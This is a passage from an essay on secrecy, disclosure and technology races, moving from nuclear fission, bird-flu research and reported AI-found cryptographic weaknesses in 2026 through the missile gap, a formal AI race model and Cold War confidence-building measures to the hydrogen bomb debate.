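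*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had insisted on an export licence. No misuse of either paper is known. That is only mildly reassuring, because the board had feared a rare event with enormous consequences. Months of argument had also given the papers far more publicity than they would otherwise have had, which is an attention hazard.

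### Encryption in December 2026

AI companies now face similar choices. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

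In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described two other attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those did not affect any system in use. It makes sense to treat the two cases differently, because publishing an attack on a cipher that banks and phones rely on would help criminals until every user had replaced it.

Part of the secret got out almost at once, though the method itself has stayed private. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the National Security Agency (NSA) had flagged in its advice of 2 December. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of codes that browsers and messaging apps use. The New York Times reported on 7 December that the flaw did affect a weaker version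 of elliptic curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

Secrecy also made the warning hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official reassuring people that they did not have to hoard food. Soghoian complains that the experts who know the details have, as he understands it, promised not to discuss them, and that frightened organisations may rush an upgrade that needs careful testing. It is unclear whether the NSA already knew about the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it did, partly because the agency's 2015 list of approved algorithms left out the 256-bit curves. This is speculation, but an agency that hides a flaw to exploit it leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else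 who finds it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to Reuters reporting summarised in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, and the NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances and give it a first look at findings. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), the industry and independent experts say that such controls would harm national security. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down.

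### How long a secret lasts

Critics of secrecy reply that it lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery, which may not take long. The Paris and Columbia groups detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other. Two laboratories produced airborne bird flu in the same year. Anthropic reportedly knew of the elliptic curve flaw by October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. In all three cases, a second group had the result before the public argument over secrecy had properly begun. Turner agreed to withhold his plutonium idea, but by July 1940, about two months later, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had put a similar proposal to the German army.

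Concealment can speed up rediscovery by showing others where to look. A Soviet physicist, for example, learned where to look from the sudden shortage of American papers on the nucleus. Similarly, anyone with a strong AI model now knows that elliptic curves are worth attacking.

Defenders of secrecy can accept all this and still argue that a delay is useful if somebody uses the time. Szilard's secrets had to last only until Germany lost the war. The encryption flaw has to stay hidden until people have changed their systems, and many organisations will take longer to do this than Anthropic and OpenAI. Even then, a spy agency that has stored old messages may be able to read them once it learns the method. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her view is compatible with withholding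 a method for a while, but it counts against the pause the government asked for, because the people protecting systems also need to know what is broken.

A dangerous virus is a harder case, because its recipe may never become safe to publish. But following a recipe takes less skill than inventing one, so secrecy can stop a small group that would never have made the discovery itself, even if it only briefly delays a state with good laboratories. AI could narrow that difference in skill. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without such safeguards, a user with little skill in cryptography might rediscover the withheld method.

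## The case for moving first, and whether races are as close as they look

Secrecy can at best delay a rival, and people who believe in strategic urgency want to use the delay to get further ahead. They don't necessarily object to public debate or treaties, but they think the rival is already working as fast as it can and won't stop while others argue, so a country that pauses will finish second.

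Supporters of moving first also think a country writes better rules when it is ahead. A country that is behind has little to offer in return for limits on its rival. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a fair example of rules written from ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it while they owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and almost every other state eventually joined.

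Waiting can also do harm. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested more than a thousand armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The Pentagon did not make the trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and in the meantime many soldiers and marines died in weaker vehicles. This is probably the best kind of case for speed, but the design was already proven, since southern African armies had used similar ones for decades.

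In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that reports to Congress, applied the argument to AI. According to MeriTalk, the top one of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission had little evidence that the race was close, and Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called that evidence "threadbare". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission calling the two countries "neck and neck", but the commission was describing important technologies in general and said that the leader varies from one to the next.

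The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted the same reasoning in the AI strategy it issued on 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is AI researchers' word for whether a system does what people intend.) The memo does not name China or any other rival, or estimate how close one might be. Its classified annex may contain an estimate, but the public cannot see it and has to trust the department that there is a race.

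### What urgency does to review

Hegseth listed testing, certification and contracting rules among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". New commercial AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how quickly projects were deploying AI, but none on how often the systems failed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that, in a speech at SpaceX, he treated barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks.

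Some people who want faster adoption still think this goes too far. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old rules were overdue for removal. But older military AI did one task and stayed the same, while a general-purpose model does many tasks and changes constantly, so passing one test proves little about the next version. Thirty days is not long to find out where a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to come to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and stop using it, which would defeat the purpose of adopting it quickly. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing publicly about the projects by mid-August. The presidential memo of June 2026 called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but it didn't make any particular office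 responsible for this or provide money for it.

Urgency also makes it harder to discuss whether the hurry is justified. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder. It adds that even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everybody.

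Governments in a hurry tend to put off negotiations too. A country in the lead may be well placed to set the rules, but it is also under less pressure to negotiate them. In 1969 and 1970 the United States led in fitting several independently aimed warheads to a single missile, and it kept testing and deploying them rather than push hard for a ban in its arms talks with Moscow. The Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American officials spent much of the next decade worrying about them. Henry Kissinger, who had helped run the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

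### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1941. German chemists had discovered fission. Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and the main heavy-water plant in Norway, and it had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. The Americans did not know that the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would probably come too late for the war, and handed most of the work back to civilian scientists.

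In late 1943 the US Army set up a mission called Alsos to follow the advancing troops and find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had proposed the plutonium route to the German army in 1940. The letters and notes showed that German physicists were still doing early experiments on reactors. The following April, Alsos found their last reactor in a cave under a castle church at Haigerloch. The reactor, 664 cubes of uranium hanging in a tank of heavy water, had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done in December 1942.

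The American project did not slow down. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted more proof than the Strasbourg papers, and the war with Japan was another reason to continue. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. The findings were secret, so most of the project's scientists had no chance to reconsider. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, left Los Alamos and seems to have been the only scientist to resign for reasons of conscience. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to Roosevelt helped start American research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information,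 and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote the remark as evidence that uncertainty about a rival led the United States to put speed before safety.

### The missile gap

The next scare began after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow could have 500 such missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

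The table compares what American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have with what it actually had. The sources are the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The figures are for launchers, except in 1957, when the agencies counted missiles.

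| Date of estimate | Main estimate, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main estimate, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA's figures) | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
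| Real number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The estimators had good evidence about missile tests, which they could track, but almost none about production or launch sites. According to the CIA history, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. They also did not know that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. It used supercooled fuel, which crews could not keep in the missile for long.

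There were clues that the numbers were too high. By August 1959 a panel of outside experts had seen 15 more Soviet tests, when it had expected 20 to 30. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, worked out that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. It would get much of the money for any American response, which Bird and Bird think probably influenced its figures. The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates, but they competed with the Air Force for money and so had their own reason to report a small Soviet threat.

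The attempt to settle the question damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 spy plane sent to photograph suspected missile sites. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, along with most of the hope for an early ban on nuclear tests.

Satellites settled the question instead. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Proving that missiles were absent took more pictures than proving they were present, because analysts had to check everywhere the missiles might be. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. They knew from the test ranges what a launch site looked like, and many of the suspected sites were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

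By then the United States had begun or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and more than 1,000 by 1965. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. His administration announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead, but it kept building missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, probably in part to make up for his lack of long-range ones.

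### When the threat was real

Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union might test an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably in mid-1953. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test. The Franck committee had come much closer in 1945 by asking how long a capable industrial country would need to build a bomb.

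After the missile gap, the estimators again underestimated Soviet missile forces. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their forecasts in the 1960s were generally too low because they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than America did. Anyone who distrusted every warning because of the missile gap would have been wrong for most of the next decade.

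So history doesn't show that rivals are, as a rule, further behind than they look. Measuring the gap is more useful, and with AI some of the measuring can be done in public. The research group Epoch AI, for example, publishes estimates of the computing capacity of AI data centres, which anyone can dispute. In 1961 the corrected figures came from secret satellites, and ordinary Americans had to wait for officials to announce them.

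The United States is probably well ahead of China in computing power, since China's Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than America's Nvidia. But computing power is only part of what makes a good model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a model close to the best American ones, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Whether that lead is comfortable depends on how much difference a few months make.

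### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this problem mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

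A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". With an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the other teams are doing.

Two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. In the first case, neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55 per cent, but its AI works only nine times in ten. Its chance of winning with an AI that works is therefore 0.55 times 0.9, which is slightly less than the 0.5 it had before. Both teams therefore take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero.

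If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the trailing team drops its precautions altogether, since a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the average risk rises to 42 per cent.

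For example, the teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If these are private, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If they are public, its lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.3, making the figures public removes the danger, because the leader can see that it has time for every precaution. Public information is more dangerous on average because closely matched teams then take large risks, however strong they are. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which happens only when both teams are weak.

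Halving enmity in this example sharply reduces the risk, to 19 per cent with private information and 23 per cent with public information. More competitors can increase the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 60 per cent even under complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill counts for little. They conceded that secrecy can hinder trust-building, an effect the model leaves out. This is a large omission because building trust is one way to reduce enmity.

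### Adding luck

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck, so they added a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one state scores 0.2 more than the other, it wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20.

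Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on how much luck matters. When luck plays a large part, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they mostly don't. A state that only suspects it is behind may still gamble. In one set of calculations, with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter less early in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more near the end, so states deciding what to reveal would want to know how far the technology has come. Openness would then be safer at the start, which agrees with Bohr's advice to approach Moscow early, though his reasons were different.

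They also found that races become more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer.

The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. It suggests that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what missiles it had. But the Soviet Union had four launchers in 1961, and the United States kept building after learning roughly that. The missile race was also mainly a contest over numbers, whereas the model is about how carefully states develop something new. The paper sensibly warns that exaggerated claims of rapid progress can make states take needless risks. But its example, excitement about language models, is less convincing now than it was when experts thought that AI able to transform society was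 decades away.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponents had just done. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that wrongly believing a rival is ahead could itself be dangerous.

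A rival that really is behind may not be reckless. According to the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is weak, or only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain where the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When winning is worth a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, presumably because a close rival still hopes to win and a distant one has little to offer. The two governments would first need to roughly agree on the size of the gap, and in August 1960 the American agencies could not agree on that among themselves.

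## The case for limited disclosure

In 1961 the Soviet government could have calmed many Americans by proving that it had only four launchers for intercontinental missiles. But all four were at one base, Plesetsk in northern Russia, so the proof might also have shown the United States where to bomb. Supporters of limited disclosure think most military secrets involve a similar trade-off between reassuring a rival and helping it. A government has to choose which facts to reveal, to whom and when, and some facts reassure a rival much more than they help it.

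### Cooperation without trust

Much of the theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960. Schelling argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, and that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages, and even spies, so that each could get information he believed.

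Schelling imagined two sides that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. They can stop at a low level if both know the numbers, but otherwise each has to build against the highest number it thinks possible. In June 1961 American agencies expected 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, so a cautious planner following this rule would have wanted just over 50 American missiles. The Soviets actually had four launchers, so three American missiles would have been enough. Schelling warned that the calculation is not this simple for real weapons.

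He also saw why Moscow might keep quiet. Disclosure could endanger its bases, and a state that reveals its weakness can no longer bluff. The Soviet Union needed a way to prove the number without revealing the location, and it could not easily find one alone.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Péczeli (2024) writes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that they considered it compatible with deterrence because both serve national security. A government could therefore share some information about its missiles with a rival while keeping the missiles themselves.

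The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this thinking to AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. They suggested, for example, that armed forces could publish how they test AI systems without revealing what those systems can do. But a rival might learn to test its own systems better and end up with more effective weapons. At the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, Ioana Puscas has catalogued the risks of military AI so that governments can look for measures to suit each one. None of these researchers expects the old measures to work unchanged. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) considered the conditions behind the early Cold War measures and concluded that copies would probably fail today.

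### A telegraph line and rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provided for a telegraph cable, not a red telephone, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each later cut the cable. Each side wrote in its own language, which left less room for misunderstanding than talking.

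The messages had to be in code, but lending a rival a good cipher machine would help the rival attack similar machines. The two governments avoided this by using tapes of random characters. The sender's machine combined each letter of the message with the next character on the tape, and the receiver's machine used an identical tape to recover the letter. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered the copies through its embassy. Cryptographers everywhere knew the method, so neither side had to reveal anything more sensitive.

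Otherwise the hotline revealed only what a leader chose to send. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The official commentary on the *Memorandum of Understanding* counts this as a success, and it probably was. But a hotline can deliver threats just as quickly. That same week the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting in Syria, and Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

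Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, Soviet and American warships had been bumping each other for years while aircraft flew mock attacks overhead. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules adopted in 1972. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, signal what they were doing, and keep out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. They could not simulate attacks or shine lights at another ship's bridge. Aircraft had similar rules.

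According to William D. Smith's *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs settled the US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement in two nine-day sessions, and the navies then met every year to review complaints in private. A captain had to disclose the ship's next manoeuvre but nothing about its weapons or orders. The United States insisted that the agreement include no rules for submarines following other submarines, presumably because the US Navy did not want to discuss how it tracked them.

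### Announcing exercises

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an invasion. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies used exercises to prepare for their invasion of Czechoslovakia. The 35 states of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) therefore agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to announce large manoeuvres. They tightened the rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) and again in the Vienna Documents from 1990 onwards. The table uses the thresholds in the *Vienna Document 1999*, which the 2011 version kept.

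| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States must announce | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | if the host wishes | from 17,000 troops | from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | none | up to three a year | up to three a year, plus visits to check declared units |
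| Soviet or Russian land covered | within 250 km of the European border | everything west of the Urals | everything west of the Urals |

A Stockholm notice gave an exercise's purpose, dates, area, troop numbers and types of unit, but not how well the troops fought or what they would do in a war. Other states could check the notice by requesting an inspection. The host government had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit the inspectors within 36, and they then had two days to inspect the area from the ground or the air. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites but could not refuse the inspection. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987. A state could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it had announced it by the previous November, and one with more than 75,000 only if it had given a further year's notice.

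The diplomats at Stockholm argued about the troop threshold until the last few days. NATO accepted a higher figure than it wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. Any threshold gives armies a reason to stay just below it. Czechoslovak critics complained that West Germany had cut its divisional exercises above the threshold from seven in 1986 to four in 1987, and was holding others with 10,000 to 12,000 troops. This may have been evasion, but smaller exercises are also less frightening, so the rule may have helped even where armies dodged it. Russia and Belarus used a similar trick in 2017, when they declared 12,700 troops for an exercise that Western officials thought was several times larger.

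The rules also exempt exercises that begin without warning to the troops themselves. In February 2014 President Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops, partly near Ukraine, while other Russian soldiers were taking over Crimea. The member states had updated the Vienna Document in 2011, after what the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* calls an 11-year deadlock, without closing this loophole. (The OSCE is the CSCE's successor.)

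### Open Skies

Open Skies began as a much bolder offer. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told him the same day that the proposal was a scheme for spying.

This was a fair objection. Soviet officials could learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and maps, while Americans knew very little about Soviet ones, so an equal exchange would have helped Washington far more. Eisenhower later admitted he had expected the Soviets to refuse. He had already approved the U-2 spy plane, which began photographing Soviet territory without permission in July 1956.

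President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect in 2002. A state that wanted to fly over another had to give 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host could examine the aircraft and its cameras, put its own people on board, or insist on supplying the plane. It could close an area for flight safety but not for secrecy. The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies.

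These rules solved some of the problems of 1955. Host countries had time to cover a secret aircraft but not to hide an army, and the camera limit excluded the best spying equipment. The United States, which had its own satellites, learned less from the flights than allies that had none. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes Open Skies, the Vienna Document and the treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe as reinforcing each other. For example, a notice might report a tank regiment, and a flight could show whether it was there.

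The Open Skies Treaty weakened when its members began to doubt that they were getting equal access. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed Baltic territory, and near its border with Georgia. The Trump administration cited these restrictions when it withdrew in November 2020. Some American officials also disliked Russian planes photographing power stations and other infrastructure, although commercial satellites could do much the same. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs to the United States, and left in December 2021 when they did not. It invaded Ukraine two months later. The remaining members still conduct flights under the treaty.

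### Whether the measures prevented anything

It is hard to prove that an announcement or a telegraph line prevented a war. Governments also tended to adopt these measures when relations were improving anyway. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first missile agreements within days of the Incidents at Sea agreement, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections at Stockholm under Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West on many other matters.

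The evidence is strongest for the naval agreement. Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to figures Pedrozo cites. The general thaw could explain some of the drop, but it cannot easily explain why nearly 150 Soviet and American warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in October 1973 without a serious incident. That month, the superpowers backed opposite sides in another Arab-Israeli war and the United States raised its nuclear alert. Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit, even though his article argues against copying it.

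According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other plans, and the agreement only changed the form of their confrontation. That is a reasonable criticism of anyone who expected the agreement to end the rivalry between the two navies, but it was still useful because it reduced collisions.

A similar agreement with China was less successful. In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that borrowed many of the 1972 provisions but left out the special signals, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. In 2009 cargo ships and civilian patrol boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover, helped block an American surveillance ship. The United States and the Soviet Union had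 both wanted their navies to move freely, but China objected to American military surveys far off its coast. Similar rules and yearly talks therefore had less effect when the two sides disagreed about whether the ships should be there.

Sceptics also complain more broadly that rivals can agree on arms control only when they get on well enough not to need it, an argument Perkovich, in *No Losers*, traces to the Cold War. Russia's behaviour before it invaded Ukraine supports this view. In January 2022 it refused a Latvian inspection under the Vienna Document, citing Covid, though the pandemic had not stopped its own military exercise. The refusal gave some warning, but satellite photographs had already shown the troops.

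Perkovich replies that the pursuit of restraint can itself improve relations. A stronger reply is that states can set up a measure while relations are good and use it after they worsen, as the navies did in 1973. Schelling wanted Soviet observers stationed around the United States in advance, because nobody would have time to choose, brief and transport them once a crisis began. Even measures that fail to prevent a clash may limit it. Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite several border agreements, but they mostly used clubs and stones. Horowitz and Scharre think earlier promises about firearms probably kept the death toll down.

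The record therefore suggests that these measures help protect against accidents when both sides want to avoid them, but offer much less protection against a government that has decided to attack.

### From tanks to software

Nearly all the Cold War successes involved things an outsider could see, such as a ship's course or a column of tanks. Even a nuclear warhead, whose design is secret, is an object that inspectors can count. Péczeli points out that inspectors cannot count many newer technologies and would find little to look at. An update could let the army's tank-finding program choose its own targets without changing the drone it runs on.

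Horowitz and Scharre suggest making rules about behaviour instead, on the model of the 1972 agreement. A state might announce that its uncrewed ships will fire only if fired on first. Rivals could see whether the ships keep to this without having to read their code. But good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of what the ships would do in a war. New software could also change their behaviour overnight, whereas an army cannot grow from 9,000 troops to 90,000 that quickly.

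States could also paint or light their vehicles to show when a computer is in control, but a rival would have to trust that the marking was accurate. Schelling thought informal limits worked best when they followed obvious lines, such as a border or a complete ban. The rule "no uncrewed ships in this strait" meets that standard fairly well, but "no ships with too much autonomy" does not, because two navies could honestly disagree about whether a vessel broke it.

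Research is even harder to describe, because its results may not exist yet and its purpose can change. The closest precedent is in biology, where members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987. But the convention has no inspectors to check whether the declarations are true.

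## Can the public debate what it cannot see?

During the Cold War, armies notified other governments of their exercises, but ordinary citizens and most legislators had to judge their own country's weapons from newspapers, budgets and official announcements. From these they could often work out what a weapon was for and roughly what it would do, but not how well it worked or when their leaders meant to use it. This missing information matters more with targeting software, which may be useful or terrible depending on how often it is wrong, than it did with the hydrogen bomb, since nobody doubted that a working one would destroy a city.

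### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American physicists and officials pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. At the end of October, eight members of the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met to advise the Atomic Energy Commission and unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of them wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

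Their report was secret, but they asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The government could name deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the bomb's main source of energy and say that nobody could develop the bomb without testing it, without explaining how to set it off.

The government published nothing of the kind. Perhaps a hundred people took part in the argument over the next three months. The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme. The few legislators who knew about it sat on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and their chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to go ahead. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three main advisers on the question for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and approved the work. He announced it the same day. Attentive newspaper readers already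 had a hint of the project, because Senator Edwin Johnson had mentioned it on television in November while arguing for tighter secrecy.

Open debate would probably not have stopped the bomb. Polls soon afterwards found a large majority in favour of building it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Debate would not have exposed the project's main technical problem either, which was that the design under discussion did not work. Most of the people who could do the calculations already had clearances, and they did not find a workable design until 1951. But voters could have judged the idea of a pledge without knowing these technical details, and the report that proposed it stayed secret until the 1970s.

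After the announcement, Hans Bethe tried to start a debate by opposing the bomb on moral grounds in the *Scientific American* article whose first printing the magazine destroyed. The commission objected to several technical sentences, although the publisher, Gerard Piel, protested that the facts were already in print, some in his own magazine. The commission seems to have worried less about the facts than about who was stating them, since readers would trust a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The moral argument appeared uncut, so the censorship probably harmed the debate less than the three months of silence before it.

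### The Progressive

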